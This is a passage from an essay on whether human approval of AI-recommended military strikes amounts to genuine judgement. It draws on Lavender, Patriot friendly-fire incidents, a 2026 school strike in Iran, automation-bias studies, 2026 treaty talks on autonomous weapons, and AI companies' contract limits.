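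If the officer's account is accurate, his check could catch a mistake only when the person listed was a woman. If ten names in 100 are wrong and two of the ten are women, he removes the two women and approves the eight men. He hasn't really judged the 90 correct names either, because he would have approved those men on the same evidence if they had been civilians.

The Israeli military says the claim that its software autonomously selects targets is completely false. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that Lavender is a database and not a list of people soldiers may attack. It says that an analyst must examine each case independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then assesses the particular strike and decides whether to carry it out.

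These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since the IDF describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. The officers may also have been describing only one stage, with closer review at a later one. But later review helps only if the reviewers have something to examine. A former senior Israeli military official said, in a story carried by the NZ Herald, that reports to senior leaders didn't indicate whether findings came from analysts or AI, which made the findings difficult to evaluate.

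None of this shows that the software caused the high number of civilian deaths in Gaza. Shany and Shereshevsky point out that anger, loose interpretations of the law and the presence of fighters among civilians may also explain it. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* argues that people remain central. For example, somebody decided that a 20-second check was enough.

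Less is public about Ukraine, whose forces use AI-enabled drones. Shany and Shereshevsky cite a March 2025 news report with a headline to the effect that humans still make the decisions. It is not clear from the headline how long they look at each target or what they can see.

### Trusting the software

American air defence crews showed the limits of human supervision long before today's kind of AI existed. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery protecting an airfield in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Two days later a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

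The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, investigated and wrote, in a passage quoted by MIT Technology Review, that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It added that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but there were no heavy missile attacks. According to the board's figures, reported by SpaceNews, Iraq launched nine tactical ballistic missiles in 30 days of major combat, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one friendly sortie in 4,500 for a missile, about half of its alarms would have been false. An operator who kept those numbers in mind would have had good reason to doubt the screen, even if the software was very reliable.

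The crews had few ways to check a doubtful identification. The system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking those aircraft. The AI Incident Database, which lists The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) under both shootdowns, describes the F/A-18 pilot as killed "upon approval to fire", so a person seems to have approved that shot. Afterwards, according to The National Interest's *Fact*, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode.

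Hawley (2017), a psychologist who led the army's efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. The Armed Forces Journal reports that an army research team recommended giving operators more effective control and reconsidering how much expertise they needed. The second recommendation matters as much as the first, because operators with more control but no better understanding might have approved the same mistakes.

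Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily *automation bias*. People also show the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, and it is hard to predict which will be stronger. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and let them change their answers after hearing a human analyst's or an AI system's conclusion. According to Shany and Shereshevsky's summary of the results, people trusted a human more than an AI when both were highly trained, but trusted the AI more when both were less trained. Those more familiar with AI were also more likely to rely on it.

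Experts can be wary of AI too. Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg found that national security experts were less likely to start military action if an AI rather than human analysts had analyzed the intelligence. In a study of decisions about cyber conflict, Christopher Whyte found that people relied on AI more readily when it assisted human intelligence-gathering than when it was the only basis for an operation.

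These experiments are evidence against the idea that people always obey computers, but we can't infer much from them about an officer on her fortieth target of the day, whose superiors bought the software and want the list by six o'clock. The Patriot crews had learned to trust their system, and an army can teach trust to people who would have been sceptical in a survey. Shany and Shereshevsky are probably right that we still don't know how much people defer to computers in targeting.

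### What approval needs

Approving an attack can amount to authoring it, but only if the approver makes her own judgement. Four conditions seem necessary.

The person approving a strike has to know what the target is and what makes it one. A score of 87 isn't a reason to kill someone, so she needs the facts behind the score, in a form that could lead her to disagree, and she needs to know how old they are. She doesn't have to inspect every intercepted call herself. Doctors rely on laboratory tests they couldn't perform, but a good doctor knows what a test tends to get wrong and when a result looks odd. Certifying the software before use would help by giving her its error rate.

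How much time the person approving a strike needs depends on what she has to judge. A few seconds may be enough to recognize a rocket launcher that is firing, but they aren't enough to work out whether a man who often changes his phone number is a fighter, particularly if she would have to ask someone else for more information.

She must also be able to refuse, and a button alone doesn't ensure that. If she has to write a paragraph to justify each refusal and nothing to justify an approval, she will approve a lot. An army can partly check for this by counting approvals. If 10 per cent of the machine's suggestions are wrong, an officer who approves 990 out of 1,000 has missed at least 90 mistakes. With a very accurate machine, even careful officers would rarely refuse, so the army would have to test them by adding some wrong targets to the list, as airports test screeners by adding images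 of guns to luggage scans.

Finally, she must be able to answer for the decision by saying what she saw and why she thought it was enough. Human authorship strictly requires only that she could do so if asked, but public authorship requires that somebody can ask her. Citizens can hardly treat a killing as their own decision, or correct the practice behind it, if the government won't tell them what happened.

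These conditions are meant to rule out approvals in which an officer relies entirely on the machine's judgement. They can look too strict, because a frightened soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide whether to fire and still be the author of his shot. But the soldier is acting on what he saw.

### A tank and a school

A 2024 Bloomberg story, excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), describes a summer 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. An AI program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers who had also been studying the images checked the proposal, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher only after they decided the program was right.

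This approval seems to pass. The soldiers could see the tank and knew why it was a target. Nobody was shooting at them, and nothing suggests they would have been in trouble for refusing. Any of them could have explained the decision the next morning. It was an easy case because the only target was an empty tank that nearly anyone could recognise. The procedure the IDF describes would also pass if its officers followed it, and it covers much harder targets.

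Human approval was not a real decision in the strike that destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reconstructs the decision from interviews with unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. The American database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown new walls and entrances by 2017, and later a soccer pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

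Many people handled the target, but the relevant knowledge didn't reach those who needed it. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it isn't clear why. Palantir told the newspaper that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Work on the target lists took minutes instead of hours. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

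Yet a senior officer did have the power to refuse. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american* relates a July CNN report, based on three unnamed sources, that the targeting system carried warnings about out-of-date intelligence and that a senior officer had to approve a target based on such intelligence before it could go on the list. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

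If that is right, the commanders made a real decision to accept old information in order to have enough targets, but they didn't judge that the building was a naval facility. The last person to judge that may have done so around ten years earlier, when it was probably true.

Accountability for the strike has also been poor. Lawmakers say the general who led the investigation submitted a report in April, but by September the Pentagon still hadn't released it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the incident remained under investigation, and President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. UN investigators concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

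*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave a different account in March. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts had missed the changes and that AI would probably have caught them, since even a simple internet search could have turned up the school. A reply on Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law blog, argues that "human error" is hard to separate from the systems that shape how people process intelligence. Both can be right. Better software might well have saved the school, but the people who approved the strike still hadn't judged what they were hitting. Palantir has since added a function that searches for reasons to disqualify a target, which is close to a machine allowed only to block strikes.

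### Time or targets

A rushed approval is hard to defend on any view of authorship. It adds little accuracy, because the person has no time to find mistakes, and no authorship, because she hasn't judged anything. It can even make matters worse. No responsible army would launch an autonomous weapon that identified objects correctly only 60 per cent of the time, but the same software seems tolerable once a person has to approve its results. Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, calls the human in the loop a convenient fallacy that shields the people responsible for mass killing from legal and political consequences. That isn't true of every system, but the temptation to use human approval this way is real.

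Considering each approval carefully takes time, which limits how many targets an army can strike. If the ten people who once worked on civilian harm at Central Command had divided 1,000 targets among them and spent an hour on each, they would have needed two and a half working weeks, and one person would have needed 25. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times weren't sure that such a review would have raised doubts about the school, but it would have given someone another chance to raise them.

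Some of the time pressure is self-imposed. A rocket launcher may drive away in two minutes, but a building that has stood in the same place for ten years can wait for another look. According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting, analysts updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. That order made sense for protecting American forces, but it neglected the targets that analysts had had the most time to check. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which is a serious military reason to hit many targets at once but not to check them so late.

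An army could have its officers spend more time on the targets where judgement matters most, which are people and buildings in towns, and approve strikes on a column of tanks quickly. It could also strike fewer targets. If it does neither, it should admit that nobody is judging the individual attacks and hold the software to the same standard as an autonomous weapon.

### A recommendation and an attack

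Shany and Shereshevsky would object to treating decision-support systems and autonomous weapons alike. They accept, for the sake of argument, that officers may defer heavily to decision-support systems, but they think the two still differ morally. An officer who defers presumably trusts the machine to tell her who is a lawful target, but she can still choose to spare one, and deferring is itself a choice. They add that the formal ability to choose is what matters, even under heavy pressure. Soldiers act under fear, orders and the influence of their comrades, yet courts still hold them responsible for war crimes.

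Elke Schwarz sees much less difference between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. In her writing on human control, including *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (2023) with Neil Renic, she argues that people who work inside a system designed for speed and scale come to see targets as the system presents them, and gradually lose the habit of moral restraint. An army can then keep a person in the loop while leaving that person almost no moral role. On this view, both kinds of system erode human agency in much the same way, and human approval mainly makes this harder to notice.

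The 20-second check is a problem for Shany and Shereshevsky. Orwell held his fire because he could see a man holding up his trousers. An officer who learns only that the target is male can formally spare him, but she has nothing to prompt her to do so. The man's chance of mercy is then hardly better than with a drone that spares people at random. The comparison with criminal responsibility doesn't help much either, because an officer can be to blame for a strike without having judged the victim's case.

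Schwarz's view leaves out some practical differences between an officer who approves strikes without looking and an autonomous weapon. If the officer does nothing, the attack doesn't happen. She can also notice and report problems with the whole process, and nearly everything the public knows about Lavender comes from officers who did. These differences don't make her the author of a strike she approved without looking. But her commander could make her the author by giving her the file and half an hour to read it, which isn't possible once a weapon has been launched with no one to review its target.

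## Treaty talks and state policy: what governments require and why

Almost every government in the talks on autonomous weapons accepts that people should have some part in deciding when force is used. They disagree about how large that part should be, whether a treaty should require it, and why it matters. Governments give the same three kinds of reasons as the public. Two are preventing mistakes and keeping somebody accountable. The third, and the only one that expresses a belief in human authorship, is that a person should decide no matter how well a machine would do it.

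### What the experts agreed

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In 2019 their group of government experts agreed on eleven guiding principles, and Shany and Shereshevsky find a vague allusion to human control in two of them. One is that interaction between humans and machines should ensure that a weapon's use complies with international law, and the other requires accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.

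The first of these two principles calls for human involvement to prevent unlawful attacks, and the second calls for it so that someone can be held accountable. Neither treats human judgement as valuable in itself. The first also allows this involvement to come at "various stages of the life cycle of a weapon", so an army could argue that careful design and testing were enough.

The experts agreed on a much longer set of elements on 4 September 2026. Their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He described a requirement of control and human judgement, again "to ensure compliance" with the law that applies in armed conflict.

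An earlier draft had left some room for another reason. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists what human control and judgement involved in that version:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack meets legal obligations and ethical considerations;
- limits on such things as the type of target, the area, the time and the number of attacks;
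- an assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission;
- a way to deactivate the weapon.

The experts then removed the references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. The objections were evidently not limited to the moral language, because most of the deleted words concern whether a machine works properly and whether anyone can find out why it acted as it did.

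Human Rights Watch had also asked the experts to put the word "human" before both "judgment" and "control". According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate quoted the phrase on the last day as "control and human judgment". She said for the record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and doesn't require constant direct control. Türkiye also holds that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier. This is close to Heller's position that whoever sets the targeting rule has already made the decision.

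Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that In den Bosch had asked delegations at an earlier session whether the law always requires human judgement while a weapon selects and engages its targets, or whether people can exercise that judgement indirectly beforehand. Türkiye's statement suggests that governments can sign the same paragraph while giving opposite answers to this question.

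They did make progress on the case of the scattered tanks, which the American directive left unclear. In den Bosch recorded that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses what to attack from within a class of targets counts as autonomous. This roughly separates a drone sent against a chosen company of tanks from one sent to find fighters in a city. The distinction doesn't match human authorship exactly, because an officer who knows the area well enough may already have judged every target in a class. It also determines only which weapons the elements cover, not which of them an army may use.

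### Why Washington prefers "judgment" to "control"

American policy still rests on the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a post on Articles of War, a blog published at West Point, mentions no revision of the directive after 2023. At the talks in March 2026, the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

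The United States gives three arguments for this. First, the law of war already requires human judgement where it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precaution. Second, fixed standards would put American forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignored them. Third, commanders, operators and the people who approve a weapon remain accountable whatever the machine does. The United States also holds that the right amount of judgement varies, so a system that shoots down drones over a base may need less human input at the time than a munition circling over a city.

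"Judgment" is closer to authorship than "control" is. A person with a finger on the off switch controls a weapon but may not have judged anyone it attacks. But the word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon decide how much judgment is required, and an officer could exercise judgment "over the use of force" only once, at launch. The argument about enemies who ignore the rules also implies that an army can have too much human judgment. That is compatible with giving human judgment some weight of its own, but not with giving it a veto.

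Russia and the United States hold similar positions on a treaty for somewhat different reasons. Russia's delegate said in September that human control is important for complying with the law of war, but that each state should choose its forms and methods. He also said that autonomous weapons had big advantages that could reduce harm. According to Reaching Critical Will, Britain agrees with the United States that the law of war doesn't itself require human control, but considers such control essential for obeying that law. In den Bosch told Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint, that some other states want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability, since the law places obligations on states and individuals and not on machines.

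Much of the official argument is about compliance and accountability, even between governments that disagree about nearly everything else. A machine that complied with the law better than soldiers do would remove a good part of that argument. Stop Killer Robots (2026) warned before the final session that the focus on legal compliance plays down the wider importance of human control. The focus is understandable, because so much of the argument against these weapons rests on mistakes, but the campaign is right that it leaves little to say about the opening case.

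### The conference of November 2026

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. Beforehand, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president told reporters some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

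The experts will therefore work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something much weaker. A News quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding instrument "is still open". The secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

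The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Russia obstructed stronger limits by dragging out the talks, according to a Guardian report relayed by LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). More than 100 states favoured a treaty, and Ukraine was among those that supported a protocol or were open to one. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

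Those 163 votes are poor evidence about moral reasons. Many of the governments have no prospect of building such weapons and would lose little by restricting them, while a government that has invested heavily has an obvious motive to find existing law sufficient. Ukraine's position is better evidence, because Ukraine uses AI-enabled drones and is fighting for its survival. But Russia also uses autonomous weapons against Ukraine, so Ukraine could want a treaty for reasons unrelated to authorship.

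Consensus also limits which reasons appear in the agreed text. If one government in 128 rejects the idea that a person should decide, the idea is left out, however many others hold it. A paragraph may also be deleted even if nobody rejected its idea. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) included a paragraph under which states would refrain from making weapons that can't be used lawfully. In den Bosch removed it in September. He explained in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026) that some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, and "should" risked weakening duties they already had.

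Diplomatic texts show fairly well which reasons governments expect their rivals to accept. These include accuracy and accountability, which may be popular because they are good reasons, or because governments can endorse them without settling a moral disagreement.

An oral promise is even weaker evidence. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. "Involved" could mean a careful review of each target or a signature on the order to launch. Without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell which the two leaders meant, or what they thought a human would add.

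### Does existing law already require a human?

If existing law required a human decision, the campaigners would have much less need for a new treaty. Shany and Shereshevsky looked for such a requirement in both the law of war and human rights law, and found better support for it in human rights law.

Shany and Shereshevsky know of no explicit rule in the law of war that requires human control. The best remaining source for such a requirement is the Martens clause, which has appeared in treaties on the conduct of war for more than a century. For cases the treaties don't cover, it refers to "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience". Shany and Shereshevsky suggest that humanity could include the freedom not to fire. Public conscience is harder to use as a basis for requiring human control, since many people's objections to autonomous weapons seem to depend on how accurate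 the weapons are.

Shany and Shereshevsky also see two dangers in relying on such a vague clause. The first is that important states may ignore the conclusions drawn from it. The ICRC once used general principles to argue that armies must use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, and important states largely ignored the argument. The second is that anyone can argue this way. Military lawyers could appeal to necessity, another general principle, to justify bombing a militant group's financial assets or holding up relief supplies. Shany and Shereshevsky would rather have a new rule written for the purpose, but they doubt states will agree on one soon.

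Eric Talbot Jensen takes the opposite side in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). He argues that the law of war doesn't require direct human control over weapons, and documents how far states differ on this. The "(and Error)" in his title is also fair, because a rule that requires human judgement will let in human mistakes. Shany and Shereshevsky don't really dispute his reading of the explicit rules, but they disagree with him about whether anything beyond those rules requires human control.

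Their main candidate is the right to life. The Human Rights Committee, the UN expert body that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, interpreted this right in General Comment 36. It said that the right includes enjoying "a life with dignity" and that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including about legal responsibility. It concluded that states should not develop or use such weapons unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other relevant law.

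The committee seems to mix all three reasons for human involvement. Responsibility is about accountability, but a lack of compassion and judgement could matter because it leads to wrongful deaths or because those qualities ought to be present in any killing. The committee didn't choose between these readings, and it asked states to assess the weapons without saying what they should conclude. The comment also isn't independent support for the scholars who rely on it, because Heyns and Shany both sat on the committee at the time. Shany and Shereshevsky say that the committee accepted Heyns's position on a dignified life.

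Human rights law then has to apply on a battlefield, where the law of war normally takes priority because it is more specific. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that the law of war neither requires nor forbids human control, so the two bodies of law don't conflict. Scholars already make a similar argument for applying human rights law to privacy during armed conflict, since the law of war hardly covers privacy.

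The comparison with privacy is only partly convincing. The law of war has almost no rules about personal data, but it has many about whom an army may kill and how. The International Court of Justice also said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a weapon doesn't need specific authorisation to be legal. Someone who agrees with Jensen can therefore treat the lack of a specific rule as permission. Shany and Shereshevsky can answer that permission to kill a soldier doesn't settle who or what may make the decision. That reading is possible, but courts and governments have almost never applied human rights law to targeting during battle, and Shany and Shereshevsky admit that states may not accept their argument.

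The farmers in the opening case face a further difficulty, because states often dispute whether they owe human rights duties to people abroad whom their forces affect. A city's police clearly owe those duties to the people they might shoot, but a brigade sending drones over another country's farms may deny that it has jurisdiction there. The legal duty is therefore firmest at home, which is also where Dorfman and Harel's theory works best.

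Perhaps more importantly, most human rights have limits. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a machine's better compliance with the law of war might outweigh both the legal duty and their moral argument. A state whose drones made far fewer mistakes than its officers would therefore have a respectable defence.

The September elements make the human rights argument a little harder to use. Human Rights Watch says that the final text narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of war alone. Den Bosch's description, "international law applicable in armed conflict", sounds wider. According to another United Nations transcript, Panama's delegate had defended the earlier draft by saying that human rights law applies in armed conflict too. Under the new mandate, though, the experts will work on the law of war.

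### The Red Cross and the Holy See

The clearest official statements that a person should make lethal decisions come from bodies that don't fight wars. In a blog post, the ICRC observed that ethical questions had often seemed an afterthought in the talks. It proposed defining human control, in ethical terms, as whatever preserves human agency and intent in decisions to use force.

In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) went further, recommending that states ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people and limit the rest to attacking "military objectives by nature". This limit would allow attacks on tanks and warships, but not on a civilian truck that is a lawful target only while it carries troops.

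The ICRC gives more than one reason for these limits. After the November conference it also called for a ban on unpredictable weapons, which is plainly about error, and it has long doubted that machines could lawfully target people in realistic fighting. But its proposed ban on targeting people would rule out the drones in the opening case however well they did in trials. Concern about mistakes would not be enough to justify banning machines that good.

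But dignity alone doesn't easily explain the rule. It would still allow an autonomous weapon to attack a tank with three people inside, who have as much dignity as three infantrymen walking behind it. Authorship explains the difference better, since an order to attack tanks usually leaves much less to judge about each target than an order to attack people.

The Holy See takes part in the talks as a state, and its objection is simpler. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. His successor, Leo XIV, has also urged quick action to restrain the weapons, CNA reports. Francis made no exception for machines that choose better than people do, so his position appears to be absolute. The Vatican can hold this position easily because it has no drones to give up and would not have to explain to families any additional deaths that resulted from rejecting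 such machines. Still, there is little reason to doubt its sincerity.

### Limits set by companies

AI companies have also had to give reasons, because armies want their models. In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, wanted its Pentagon contract to restrict fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on access for "any lawful use", according to Articles of War. OpenAI then reached an agreement that referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

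Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement that February. He said that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical for national defence. His argument is mainly about error, and good enough trial results would answer it. OpenAI's limit, as Articles of War describes it, depends on the government's own rules, so it would presumably loosen if the Pentagon rewrote its directive to require less human judgement.

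Dorfman and Harel's theory gives some support to the Pentagon's position on who should set the limits. Citizens can correct a ministry's policy through their representatives, but they cannot change a company's terms of service this way, even when those terms protect human judgement better than the ministry's policy does. A company may still refuse to sell something, as a private person may. But if citizens want an officer to decide whom their army kills, they will need to write that requirement into their country's law, because a supplier can drop the condition from its next contract.
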